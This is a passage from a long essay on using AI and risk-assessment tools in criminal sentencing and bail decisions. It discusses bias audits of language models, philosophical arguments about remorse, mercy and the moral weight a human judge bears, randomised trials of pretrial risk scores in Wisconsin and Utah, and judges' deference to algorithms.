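If a model's stated reason for reducing the 19-year-old's sentence is that his friends led him into the burglary, testers could rewrite the file so that he planned it himself. If he still gets ten months, the stated reason probably had little effect on the sentence. Testers should try several versions, though, because another reason might have been enough to keep the sentence at ten months. Hu and colleagues' audit covers the bottom row, and most of the models did badly. Spamann and Kloehn's experiment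 in effect gave human judges a test from the same row by changing the defendant's irrelevant characteristics, and GPT-4o did better on it than the judges did.

The same method works for moral questions outside the law, such as why the care robot stops its patient from buying bread. The method can show that the model reduced a sentence by six months because the defendant was young, but not that six months is the right reduction.

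These results may not describe the newest models. Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Hu and colleagues used mostly small and medium-sized models available by mid-2025. The newest model Suttle and Lillis tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more capable models have come out since. Newer models might well be steadier when testers swap the arguments, because the large commercial models in Suttle and Lillis's experiments were steadier than most of the small ones. There is less reason to expect newer models to be fairer, because Hu and colleagues found that newer and larger models were no less biased. The one reasoning model they mention testing, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had about as many problems as the rest.

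## Remorse, mercy and the duty to face the person sentenced

Suppose a sentencing program passed every test of this kind. It gives the 19-year-old burglar ten months, suspended, because his older friends led him into the crime, and that is the right sentence. The court emails it to him with a page of sound reasons. Some philosophers and lawyers think the sentence would still not be fully just, because its justice depends partly on the exchange between the judge and the person in front of her.

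If they are right, a machine could impose sentences of the same length as an excellent judge's and still leave something out. We still need to know what would be missing and how often human judges provide it.

### Punishment as communication

A burglar who pays a £500 fine and a shopkeeper who pays £500 in tax lose the same amount, but only the fine expresses blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* treats condemnation as what distinguishes punishments from taxes and mere penalties.

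The philosopher Antony Duff (2024), in *Communicative Theory*, goes further and justifies punishment as communication. By communication he means a rational, two-way process, unlike the expression of blame, which takes only a speaker. He interprets the common thought that wrongdoers shouldn't get away with it as a demand that they answer for what they did. A criminal trial calls the defendant to account. After a conviction, the political community uses punishment to tell the offender that he did wrong. By undergoing this burden, the offender makes a kind of reparation, which conveys to the community that he recognises his crime and is sorry for it. Duff thinks this is why punishment has to be a burden and not merely a telling-off. He gives deterrence a secondary role.

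On this view, the 19-year-old's sentence should let him make amends, perhaps through unpaid work or by compensating the owner of the ring from his wages. A program could choose that sentence and print the court's censure. It is harder to see how a program could receive his apology on the community's behalf, even if it printed a gracious reply. But the owner of the ring or a probation officer could hear the apology. Duff's theory seems to require that somebody listen to the offender, but it is less clear that the same person must also decide the length of the sentence.

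### A sentence that someone can stand behind

The legal scholar Antje du Bois-Pedain (2017), in *In Defence of Substantial Sentencing Discretion*, gives a reason for wanting the same person to do both. She observes that many court judgments only enforce an obligation that already exists. If you reverse into my car, you owe me the cost of the repair whether or not I sue, and you can settle by paying it. A burglar who has stolen goods worth £100 can't settle his punishment himself, because he owes, say, a £500 fine and 50 hours of community service only once a court has chosen them. Nothing about breaking into a house determines those figures.

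A sentence therefore creates a new burden, and du Bois-Pedain thinks its purpose is partly to set reasonable terms on which the community will go on living with the offender. To do this well, a judge needs enough discretion to consider directly what punishment is for and how it will affect this person. The hearing then becomes a moral interaction, in which the judge imposes a sentence for reasons she can give and endorses. A judge who only looks up the sentence in a grid can tell the offender that the case falls into box A5, but if the offender asks why box A5 means five years, she can only answer that she didn't make the grid.

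German judges traditionally ask the accused whether he accepts the judgment. They have a procedural motive, since they may not shorten their written reasons if he plans to appeal. But du Bois-Pedain points out that it would be odd to ask this in a civil case, where the judge often announces the decision to an empty room.

Some judges stay involved with the people they sentence after the hearing. In a British study by Jessica Jacobson and Mike Hough, one judge had ordered drug treatment for a married couple he thought "worth taking a gamble on", and was pleased when they became ready for work and social services returned their six children. It wasn't unusual for judges to arrange for offenders who breached a community order to come back to them, so that they could see how the offenders were doing. This also gives judges a little of the feedback they usually lack.

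Du Bois-Pedain argues that this personal involvement leads to better sentences. Her evidence includes interviews about the American federal guidelines, which judges had to follow until 2005. One judge remembered sentencing before the guidelines as "a tremendous moral burden" and said the guidelines had to some extent absolved judges of responsibility for overly harsh sentences. A chief federal defender described judges who held 20 or 30 hearings a day and "just read out centuries of time". Du Bois-Pedain concludes that this moral burden is the best protection against excessive punishment, because most judges are reluctant to do terrible things to people unless they can pass the responsibility to someone else.

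She may well be right, but the grid's high numbers could also explain the harsh sentences, and a lenient grid might have produced lenient sentences from judges who felt nothing. She also acknowledges that some judges don't share their colleagues' reluctance to imprison. Researchers disagree about what judges mean when they say that prison was "unavoidable". Jacqueline Tombs and Elizabeth Jagger, who interviewed Scottish sentencers, interpret it as a denial of responsibility. Du Bois-Pedain thinks that a judge who says this is taking responsibility for concluding that no other sentence would be reasonable.

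*Justice by Algorithm*, a paper in *Criminal Justice Ethics*, considers what would be lost if a program's sentences were just as good as a judge's. It compares an imaginary Judge Judy, who decides for herself, with an imaginary Judge Joe, who always follows ProTRACTOR, a program that performs exactly as well as she does. We can ask Joe to justify relying on the program, but it makes no sense to ask him to answer for each sentence. If the program had a hidden racial bias, for example, the biased sentences would not reflect Joe's values. When Judy gives someone the maximum, she tells him how wrong his crime was compared with others, but Joe has no opinion about the crime to express when he gives the same sentence.

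The paper nevertheless allows for sentencing by algorithm. It argues that public condemnation matters partly because it shows victims that their community takes their rights seriously, and that anyone with standing to speak for the community could deliver it. That might include public officials who designed the program and chose to treat some burglaries as worse than others. Engineers at a private company would qualify only if democratic bodies effectively controlled their work. If the program learned its weights from data, perhaps nobody would be responsible for them in the right way. It would therefore be easier to trace condemnation to someone with standing if the program were written by hand, like the one Thomsen proposes, than if it were a language model.

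This might satisfy the owner of the ring, who would know that officials acting for the public had thought about how serious it is to take something irreplaceable. It does less for the 19-year-old, because although the officials can tell him what they think of burglaries like his, they have never heard of him and can't respond if he says he thought the house was about to be demolished.

### Remorse in the dock

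Remorse can matter to a court in two ways. In Duff's theory, the offender's apologetic recognition of his crime is part of what punishment should convey. Sentencers also treat remorse as evidence, because someone who is sorry may be less likely to reoffend and may need less of a lesson.

Judges who are undecided about prison look hard for such evidence. Hough, Jacobson and Andrew Millie watched courts deal with borderline cases and concluded that sentencing could become "a search for hope". Du Bois-Pedain describes a 47-year-old man who, after a series of disturbances, waved a knife at the father of the abusive family next door. He felt terrible about it and sought help for his drinking, and the judges took this as a sign that they could respond more mildly.

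The same attention can count against a defendant. A Scottish sheriff imprisoned a 31-year-old first offender for dangerous driving and drink driving, saying the man had no idea he had done anything wrong and had listened to his own lawyer with "an extremely arrogant sort of look on his face". A Dutch judge thought some young men charged with armed robbery were indifferent to what they had done, and sentenced them accordingly. Both judges may have been right, but a frightened man can look arrogant, and a teenager who grew up in care may have learned to hide his feelings.

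John Hogarth's study of magistrates in Ontario gives some reason to doubt such impressions. The magistrates filled in more than 2,400 forms about their sentences. Their beliefs about punishment made no difference to how serious they thought the crimes were, but were closely associated with how much premeditation they saw and how they perceived offenders' attitudes to their crimes. The magistrates may have sentenced different kinds of people, but they seem partly to have seen the attitudes their own beliefs led them to expect.

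One judge in Jacobson and Hough's study accepted that there are "actors in the dock" and that he might sometimes be conned, but said he would rather make that mistake than reject the pleas of someone who had genuinely reformed. A judge with this attitude could reasonably prefer a less accurate way of judging remorse. Suppose 100 defendants say they are sorry, and 60 of them mean it. A judge who believes them all is wrong about 40. A judge who goes by demeanour, and is right 65 per cent of the time for sincere and insincere defendants alike, is wrong about only 35, but 21 of those are sincere defendants.

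| | Believes everyone | Goes by demeanour |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere apologies accepted | 40 | 14 |
| Sincere apologies rejected | 0 | 21 |
| Total errors | 40 | 35 |
| Total if rejecting a sincere apology counts double | 40 | 56 |

The second judge makes fewer mistakes, but they do more harm overall if rejecting a sincere apology is twice as bad as accepting a false one. With these numbers, she would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time for studying faces to be better than believing everyone. However, if judges believed everyone, anyone who apologised would get a shorter sentence for remorse.

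Courts have better evidence than how remorseful a defendant looks. Dutch judges routinely check whether a defendant has sought help for an addiction and whether he has a job or is studying. A program could use these facts as well as a judge could, and a convincing show of remorse might affect its decision less. If remorse matters only as evidence, it gives us little reason to prefer a human judge.

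The case is different if remorse is something an offender offers and another person receives. When the 19-year-old says he is sorry, a judge can tell him that she believes him, and he may care about this even if it doesn't shorten his sentence. Her assurance is less valuable if she believes everyone, and she may do harm if she wrongly tells him, in front of his family, that he isn't sorry.

### Where mercy fits

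Another judge in Jacobson and Hough's study gave a prolific burglar an unexpectedly short prison sentence because his long-term partner was dying of cancer. The judge called this mercy. But if the partner's illness meant that the burglar deserved a shorter sentence, the judge was being just rather than merciful. If he still deserved the usual sentence, a burglar whose partner is healthy can complain that he got more time for the same crime.

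Du Bois-Pedain accepts that the sentence may have been too lenient by ordinary standards. But she thinks mercy is an independent value that lets a judge recognise that some things are more important than punishing the guilty. In her view, we should prefer to live in a world where nobody has to abandon a dying partner. The judge also acknowledged that there was more to this man than burglary. Her other examples include a driver whose own child died in the crash he caused. A Scottish sheriff in a study she cites considers mercy last, after using mitigation to reach the appropriate sentence.

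This answers the healthy man's partner, who doesn't need him in the same way, but not a third burglar whose partner is also dying and whose judge sends him to prison for the full term. If that burglar has a legitimate complaint, mercy starts to look like a rule.

Netanel Dagan and Shmuel Baron (2023), in *The Compassionate Computer*, use a similar distinction, between justice mercy and pure mercy, to ask whether an algorithm could be merciful. Justice mercy adjusts a sentence to keep it proportionate, for instance because prison would be unusually harsh for someone who is very ill. A deductive algorithm, which applies rules that people have written, could include such reasons as far as they can be reduced to a calculation. Pure mercy departs from justice and is unpredictable. They think it could enter mainly through an inductive algorithm, which learns from past cases.

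Like any model trained on past sentences, an inductive algorithm could copy judges' biases, for instance by sparing men with dying wives but not men with dying boyfriends. *When Mercy Discriminates*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, recommends a more categorical approach. It points to clemency and compassionate release schemes that had broad categories of eligibility and were lenient without producing racial disparities. A court could shorten the sentence of every offender whose partner has less than six months to live. This would be fairer to the third burglar, and a simple program could administer it. But offenders would then be entitled to the reduction, and many people would say it was no longer mercy.

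Stephen Henderson and Kiel Brennan-Marquez argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that a humane legal system needs mercy and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. Part of their disagreement with Dagan and Baron may be about what "mercy" means. A machine can produce mercy if the word means a kind of result, such as a sentence below what the offender deserves, but probably can't if it means a person's choice not to insist on the full penalty when she could.

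The second meaning seems closer to ordinary usage. A program that halved one sentence in fifty at random would be unpredictable and depart from justice, but nobody would call it compassionate. A learning algorithm would do better, because it would respond to the facts that had moved judges in the past. The burglar would get the same last months with his partner whether such a program or a judge decided his sentence, and he would probably care more about that time than about whether the decision was called mercy.

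### Why the loss might remain when the sentence is right

Some of these arguments suggest that human involvement leads to better sentences. Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that it matters even when it makes no difference to the sentence. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. We owe everyone recognition respect, which is the respect due to a person simply as a person, whatever we think of his merits. She takes this idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall.
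2. A judge has duties of justice and respect towards the particular defendant in her court, much as a doctor has duties of care towards her patient. When someone in such a role has to make a life-changing decision about a person, respect requires someone to bear its moral weight. This means endorsing the decision for this person, with an awareness of what it means for his life.
3. A machine can pursue goals and respond to its surroundings, but it can't take responsibility in this sense. It isn't self-conscious, has no emotions, and doesn't share the human vulnerability that makes compassion possible.
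4. If a machine makes the decision and a person only reports it, nobody bears its weight, so the defendant doesn't get the respect he is owed.
5. None of this depends on the decision being wrong. The loss therefore remains even if human experts agree with the machine.

This problem arises even when the machine makes no mistake, unlike the familiar worry that nobody will be accountable when it does. Susienka considers the reply that an unbiased machine would treat everyone as equals by judging everyone the same way. She answers that equal treatment isn't enough, because no defendant would have a judge who recognised him as a human being of equal worth.

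The argument depends mostly on the second step. Two judges might pass the same sentence in the same words, one understanding what she is doing to the defendant and the other thinking about her holiday. Susienka's view implies that the second judge failed her defendant, even if he never finds out. That seems right, in the way that a friend who visits you in hospital only to impress someone else has failed you. But it is hard to say how serious the failure is. Most people would surely choose the distracted judge if the attentive one was likely to give them an extra year by mistake. Susienka allows that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, but asks us to be honest about what we give up.

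She overstates one supporting point when she says that an algorithm judges people by data about others, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". If 35 in 100 people with one record reoffend and five in 100 with another do, a court has some reason to worry more about a person with the first record. Her complaint also applies better to a points system than to a language model given the letter from the 19-year-old's employer.

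The fourth step allows a compromise. By Susienka's definition, a judge who carefully considered a program's proposal and endorsed it for this defendant could bear the weight of the decision. But she doubts that judges would often override a machine, given the pressure to conform, and thinks the arrangement would still weaken their sense of responsibility.

Susienka's second argument concerns the people who stop deciding. A judge who must apply a harsh law to a particular person has to ask whether the law is right, and a society that hands over such decisions may stop asking. Ilaria Iannuccilli, in *A Philosophical Approach to Judicial AI*, quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor's similar view that "we would be diminished as creatures" if we couldn't act justly without machines, even if the machines produced the most just outcomes possible. This is a good reason to keep some moral decisions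 for ourselves, but a weaker reason to keep sentencing decisions, because the defendant would suffer for our mistakes. Similarly, we wouldn't let a surgeon operate by hand just to maintain her skills if a robot was clearly safer.

### Judges who could be defendants

Shared vulnerability is central to *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, in which Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves. A juror who convicts someone this year could be a defendant next year, so she judges with the thought "there but for the grace of God", and the community governs itself instead of submitting to something outside it. They joke that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In their later paper, they say this reason for human judgement would still apply if machines became demonstrably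 better in every utilitarian sense.

Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. One end might be to stop people from imposing punishments they wouldn't accept for themselves. Legislators who adopted a sentencing program would be subject to it too, so they would have some reason to keep it humane.

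Roles are also less reversible in practice than in law. A judge could in theory face a burglary charge, but she is unlikely to have grown up in care or to need the approval of two older men who are planning a burglary. The same is true of legislators, which also weakens the reply. Jurors may have more in common with defendants, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the jury trial, but in England juries decide guilt and judges pass sentence.

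The political theorist Sonali Chakravarti, writing in The Conversation in 2026, finds a related value in jurors' doubts. She discusses the film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge gives a police officer 90 minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5 per cent to 92 per cent or die. Such a score measures the amount of uncertainty. Chakravarti argues that jurors must also consider what kind of uncertainty it is, and whether they need to discuss the case further or the evidence is too weak. A small doubt about a witness's eyesight, for example, is different from a small doubt that remains because nobody checked the defendant's alibi.

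A program could point out the unchecked alibi too, but the jurors' reluctance would be harder to replace. Chakravarti cites the legal historian James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christians' fear of taking on a task they thought belonged to God. Whitman suggests that a unanimous verdict gives jurors moral comfort because all twelve share the responsibility. Chakravarti thinks struggling with doubt helps jurors remember that responsibility.

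Susienka worries that when people share a decision, its weight can be spread so thinly that nobody feels it. Twelve jurors who have argued in one room for two days probably do feel it. We can be less confident about the officials, contractors and statisticians who each worked on part of a sentencing program, most of whom will never know the name of anyone it sends to prison.

### Comparing machines with real courts

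So far we have compared AI with an ideal court. Vincent Chiao, who contributed to the collection *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this comparison is unfair. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter by critics of his in the same book, Chiao holds that we should compare computers with the courts that came before them, not with an ideal that no court has achieved.

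Short hearings are a serious challenge to the relational view. A judge who holds 30 hearings in an eight-hour day has 16 minutes for each, including the lawyers' speeches. She may not look at the defendant for more than a few seconds. If recognition respect requires her to understand what the sentence means for his life, many defendants don't get that respect now, and a machine couldn't take it away. Du Bois-Pedain could answer that the federal judges in the example were working under guidelines that had removed their discretion, so it shows what happens when people make judges behave like machines. That is fair about the federal courts, but a judge with full discretion and a long list of cases is also short of time.

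Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?*, by the same team as the critical chapter, concedes that human judges have trouble with reasons too. A judge can explain only the influences she is aware of, so her brain is also a black box, and judges are inconsistent. The post still maintains that a human judge can address the offender, the victim and the public as one moral agent speaking to others, which a machine may never be able to do.

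In their chapter, they reply to Chiao that we can't tell whether a change is an improvement unless we know which ideal we are trying to approach. They would measure both judges and machines by whether they can make legitimate sentencing decisions.

Chiao's position seems right for some changes. If a program made sentences depend less on the defendant's race and changed nothing else, we could call that an improvement without agreeing on an ideal. But his critics are right about changes that make one thing better and another worse. If a program made sentences more equal but eliminated the hearing, we couldn't decide whether the gain in equality justified the loss of recognition just by comparing the program with the status quo.

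Both sides could also consider alternatives to a hurried judge or no judge. If a program did the calculations, a judge might have time to listen to the 19-year-old and explain the sentence to him. But du Bois-Pedain worries about judges who only pronounce sentences that other people have decided. It would be odd to call the conversation a hearing if nothing the 19-year-old said could change the sentence, even if the conversation was kind.

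### What a defendant might choose

The Leiden authors report that many people would rather have a human judge, though they give no figures. They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, a general distrust of machine decisions that is stronger when symbolic values are involved.

Some of the preference for human judges may rest on a mistake. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans make decisions. People who learned how little a judge's explanation reveals might prefer human judges less strongly. But they might want a human judge because they want somebody to hear them, in which case learning this wouldn't change their preference. We can't learn which of these reasons people have by asking only which judge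 they prefer.

Most of du Bois-Pedain's evidence about hearings comes from judges and from researchers who watched them at work. Judges are better placed to say that sentencing weighs on them than to say that offenders feel respected, since an offender who has just received a four-year sentence may not notice that the judge looks sad.

Some people would accept machines. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She accepts that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge, and wouldn't necessarily stop them from having one. *Justice by Algorithm* cites the writer Pamela McCorduck's suggestion that many members of disadvantaged groups would rather take their chances with an impartial computer. It also discusses the philosopher Tommie Shelby's argument that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes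 may have no standing to condemn them. A defendant who agrees with Shelby may not want a judge's recognition.

A shorter sentence is also worth a great deal. In the Virginia study that Tulane University reports, recommendations based on risk scores made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 per cent for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. Jail terms fell by nearly a month on average for defendants with such a recommendation. We should probably ask defendants whether a respectful hearing is worth an extra month in jail, since they would serve it.

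Those defendants still had a human judge, though. The study also found that racial bias persisted, so the shorter sentences were not always more equal. *Algorithms Have Potential To Reduce Sentencing Disparities*, by Aaron Horowitz, Kristian Lum and colleagues, proposes making the federal system less harsh and less unequal by using data to scrutinise the system instead of scoring the people in it. That approach also wouldn't require anyone to choose between equality and a hearing.

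If the choice did arise, a defendant might have a right to insist on a human judge. Susienka argues for a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would leave its limits to public debate. Decisions about liberty would be obvious candidates. Susienka cites earlier work on such a right, including Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and John Tasioulas's *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022).

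A right of this kind protects a defendant who wants to be heard without forcing a hearing on one who would rather be sentenced by the program. But other people have an interest in his choice. The owner of the ring may want a judge to acknowledge what she lost, and Susienka thinks citizens harm themselves when they give up such decisions.

The choice might not be very free, either. Courts already reduce sentences for people who plead guilty and so give up their trial. If the program's sentences were reliably two months shorter than a judge's, or if choosing a judge meant waiting in custody for a hearing, many defendants would choose the program even if they very much wanted someone to listen to them.

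## What happens when judge and machine share the decision

In courts that use risk scores, judges usually treat the program's output as advice and make the decision themselves. Ideally, each makes up for the other's weaknesses, because the judge can see facts that nobody recorded and the program treats the recorded facts consistently. But a judge could also follow the advice when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right, and the two together might then do worse than either alone.

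### A trial in Wisconsin

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they believe is the first randomised trial of a risk score in real criminal cases. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, at the hearing where a judge decides whether an arrested person can go home on a "signature bond", a signed promise to return, or must first deposit cash bail.

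A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout only for even-numbered cases. The printout showed the person's Public Safety Assessment scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal record they were based on. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors couldn't choose which group a case went into. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and time in the area.

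The interim data cover 1,891 people from the first year of hearings, with a year of follow-up for each:

| | Score withheld (943 people) | Score shown (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later missed court | 218 | 221 |
| Signature bond, did not miss court | 487 | 484 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |

The judge gave a signature bond to 705 people in each group. The score could still have helped the judge choose who should get one, so we need to compare mistakes. One mistake is to give a signature bond to someone who then misses court, and the table shows how often that happened. The other is to demand cash from someone who would have come to court without it, which nobody can observe.

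Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that random assignment avoids this problem, because the groups with and without the score should contain about the same share of people who would come to court on a signature bond. With the score, the judge gave signature bonds to three fewer such people, so about three more of them must have faced cash bail. There were also three more missed court dates. After adjusting for the slightly different group sizes, the total error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher with the score, which could easily be chance. The same calculation for new arrests gives a rate 1.7 points lower, which could also be chance.

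Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. But by a rough calculation, the margin of error for missed court dates is seven percentage points either way, so the score could have had a modest benefit or harm that the trial did not detect.

The judge followed the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when it was on the printout. That looks like a lot of deference until we learn that the judge made the recommended decision in 69.9 per cent of cases without seeing the recommendation. Seeing it therefore brought the judge into line in only about one extra case in 18. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate for cases where the judge saw the score, but the published counts show that it is the rate for the other group.)

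When the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following it would have produced more errors than leaving the decision to the judge, particularly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. Replacing the judge with a language model would also have led to worse decisions.

A score with little overall effect may still change who benefits. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

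### Judges in Utah, and the wider evidence

A later trial had different results. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where the judges were generally harsher than the same tool. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges ordered it in about 20 per cent of cases if they couldn't see the recommendation and about 28 per cent if they could. The advice evidently made them more lenient, although these raw percentages don't show whether the extra releases were wise.

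Utah's judges made this first decision on paper, from the charges, an officer's paragraph or two about the arrest and whatever criminal records they looked up. There was no hearing, so they never met the defendant or heard from his lawyer. Keeping a judge in charge therefore doesn't guarantee the kind of exchange with the defendant that du Bois-Pedain and Susienka value.

Outside these trials, most of the evidence is weak. *Impact of risk assessment instruments on rates of pretrial detention, postconviction placements* (Viljoen et al., 2019) combined the results of 22 observational studies. Risk tools were associated with less incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If 30 in 100 people would be locked up without a tool, that ratio implies about 21 with one. Reoffending was also lower, with an odds ratio of 0.85, which would mean about 27 in 100 people reoffending instead of 30.

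The tools may not have caused these gains. When the researchers removed the studies with a high risk of bias, the results were no longer statistically significant, and the researchers rate the strength of the evidence as low. A county that adopts a risk tool may also be reforming its courts in other ways, and an observational study can't easily separate the effects of the tool from those of the other reforms.

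The evidence on race is similar. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles. Eight reported that tools had reduced disparities in legal decisions, and three reported that the tools had a disparate impact. Lawson and colleagues also say that good studies are scarce.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people make limited use of an algorithm's advice. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's prediction. In another, participants with advice predicted better than those without it, but considerably worse than the algorithm.

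### Deference

Critics of risk scores often worry about automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more authority than it deserves. In *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, Pruss says this bias is plausible in overloaded courts with tired judges, and points to accidents in which pilots relied on faulty cockpit data.

So far, judges don't seem to behave like those pilots. The Dane County judge rejected a quarter of the recommendations. Virginia's judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion, and their tool's effect weakened over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

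Frequent overrides are reassuring only if judges override in the right cases. Pruss cites research from Kentucky in which judges were more likely to reject a low-risk rating and impose harsher conditions if the defendant was Black. A tool that rated everyone fairly could therefore still produce unfair results, because judges would accept low-risk ratings more readily for white defendants. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied also did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The studies offer more evidence of judges overriding algorithms for bad reasons than of judges deferring to them too much, which is the more common fear.

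This might change with better machines, because a score from one to six is easier to disregard than a written argument. A language model can produce a page of fluent reasons for ten months in custody, quoting the guideline correctly and mentioning the 19-year-old's difficult childhood. A judge with 20 more cases that day might find little to add.

### A narrower view of sentencing

Advice can also influence a judge who never defers to it, by changing what she thinks about. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, calls this "philosophy anchoring". COMPAS presents its results as three bar charts, each with a score from one to ten. No chart shows how much punishment the offender deserves or what would help him reform. Donohue fears that the clear scores will outweigh these vaguer considerations, so that judges concentrate on incapacitation, preventing crime by locking people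 up.

He contrasts this with "starting-point anchoring", in which a guideline's suggested range pulls the judge towards a particular term. A guideline range can at least reflect several purposes of punishment, whereas a tool built to predict reoffending reflects only one, however accurate it is.

Donohue also suggests that judges will find a sophisticated tool harder to override than a guideline. This part of his argument is weaker, because judges often override scores and most of the tools are simple. He supports his main claim more with reasons than with evidence, though he cites an experiment by the legal scholar Sonja Starr that suggests numerical risk estimates may change how people weigh the aims of sentencing.

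The Virginia results fit Donohue's worry. After the state introduced its risk score, young defendants' sentences rose relative to those of older defendants. Judges may have started to see youth more as a danger and less as an excuse. Or they may have given risk the same weight as before but learned from the score that young defendants were riskier than they had thought. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving judges files that differ in how much the offender was to blame, some with a score attached and some without. Donohue would be right if blame affected the sentence less when a score was attached, even a score that told the judges nothing new about risk.

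Pruss argues that risk scores change how people understand sentencing, an effect she calls domain distortion. She claims that the scores presuppose legal formalism, because they produce the same recommendation from the same facts and can't reinterpret the law as the world changes. This claim seems too strong. A thermometer always gives the same reading at the same temperature, but a doctor who uses one isn't committed to treating patients mechanically. Pruss accepts that in practice her point depends on how much the score influences the judge.

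Her other claim is more convincing. Courts normally separate liability, which is whether someone broke the law, from sentencing, which is what the punishment should be. A risk score brings possible future liability into the sentence for a present crime. Using a score that draws on facts unrelated to past offending, such as education or family relationships, makes sense only if the purpose of punishment is to control crime. A court could adopt that philosophy without debating it. But judges already considered future risk before scores existed, as Pruss points out, so nobody knows how much difference the tools have made.

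One possible remedy is a machine that advises on every aim of sentencing at once. Donohue describes how the United States Sentencing Commission tried something like this in 1986, using committees instead of computers. A "Crime Control" committee had data on much of the federal system but never produced a workable draft. A "Just Deserts" committee tried to list and quantify every harm an offence could cause, and its proposal required users to calculate the fourth root of the property damage. A modern computer could do that calculation easily, but somebody would still have to explain why the formula was fair. Other commissioners called the proposal unworkable, and the final guidelines relied more on what judges had done in the past.

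A more modest remedy is to give judges better advice about safety. Suppose two men each have a 35 per cent chance of rearrest if the court releases them on a signature. Cash bail would reduce the risk to 15 per cent for one man but raise it to 45 per cent for the other, perhaps because he would sit in jail and lose his job. Both men would get the same risk score. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would account for the likely results of each decision and how much each result matters. They have worked out the mathematics but have not built such a score for courts.

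### Loss of skill

Machine advice might weaken judges' skill at sentencing over time by leaving them too little practice. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) discusses an argument by the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who start from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it. They argue that if machines take over decisions such as hiring and lending, we will exercise our judgement less and gradually lose it. For an Aristotelian, this would be bad even if the machines decided well, because using practical wisdom is part of living a good human life.

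A case from before risk scores suggests that courts can also lose skill when judges resign, even if those judges' own skills haven't deteriorated. In *Practical Wisdom* (2011), Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe describe Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge who had to sentence a man for robbing a taxi driver with a toy gun. He had lost his job and panicked about supporting his family. She gave him 11 months and let him out during the day to work. Prosecutors appealed, and a higher court insisted on the minimum sentence. Forer imposed it, then resigned because she didn't want to be a judge if she couldn't use her own judgement. If machines leave judges with little to decide, those who care most about deciding well may be the first to leave.

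Yang replies that even very advanced moral machines need not have this effect. Following Aristotle, he holds that people are responsible for an action only if they control it and know what they are doing. A sophisticated machine might have enough control, but the required knowledge includes seeing what matters morally, which Yang thinks depends partly on feelings such as pity and shame. Since the machine can't bear responsibility, people can't hand their moral decisions over to it. They have to keep deliberating, and a good machine could help them get better at it.

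The weak point is the step from "people must" to "people will". The pilots in Pruss's example were responsible for their passengers and still relied on bad data. Responsibility gives a judge a reason to stay alert, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will.

None of the trials or reviews described here measured whether judges lose skill. Their frequent overrides suggest that judges still exercise their own judgement, though not necessarily that they are improving it. The public may lose very little if judges get worse at predicting who will reoffend, since most were already poor at it, but it would be far worse if they forgot how to tell a ringleader from a frightened follower.

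### A judge who only signs

Unlike the imaginary Judge Joe, who always obeys his program, real judges who use risk scores don't always follow them. But a court might gradually come to work like Joe's while everyone still called the judge the decision-maker, and her main function might then be to take the blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a similar way, a human operator with little real control can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

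A judge who can override a program is harder to excuse than most such operators. Suppose the program recommends 14 months for the 19-year-old because it counted his old shoplifting conviction twice, and the judge adopts the recommendation. She had control, since she could have rejected it. Whether she is to blame depends on what she knew or should have found out. If the program listed its inputs and she didn't read them, she is clearly at fault. If the makers kept its workings secret and the court gave her five minutes, much of the blame belongs to the makers and the court.

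Judges already have more to fear from releasing someone who reoffends than from jailing someone harmless, and even more so if the machine had advised against the release. A judge can bear the moral weight of her decisions only if the court gives her enough time and information to disagree with the machine, and does not punish her every time such a disagreement turns out badly.

### What the law requires

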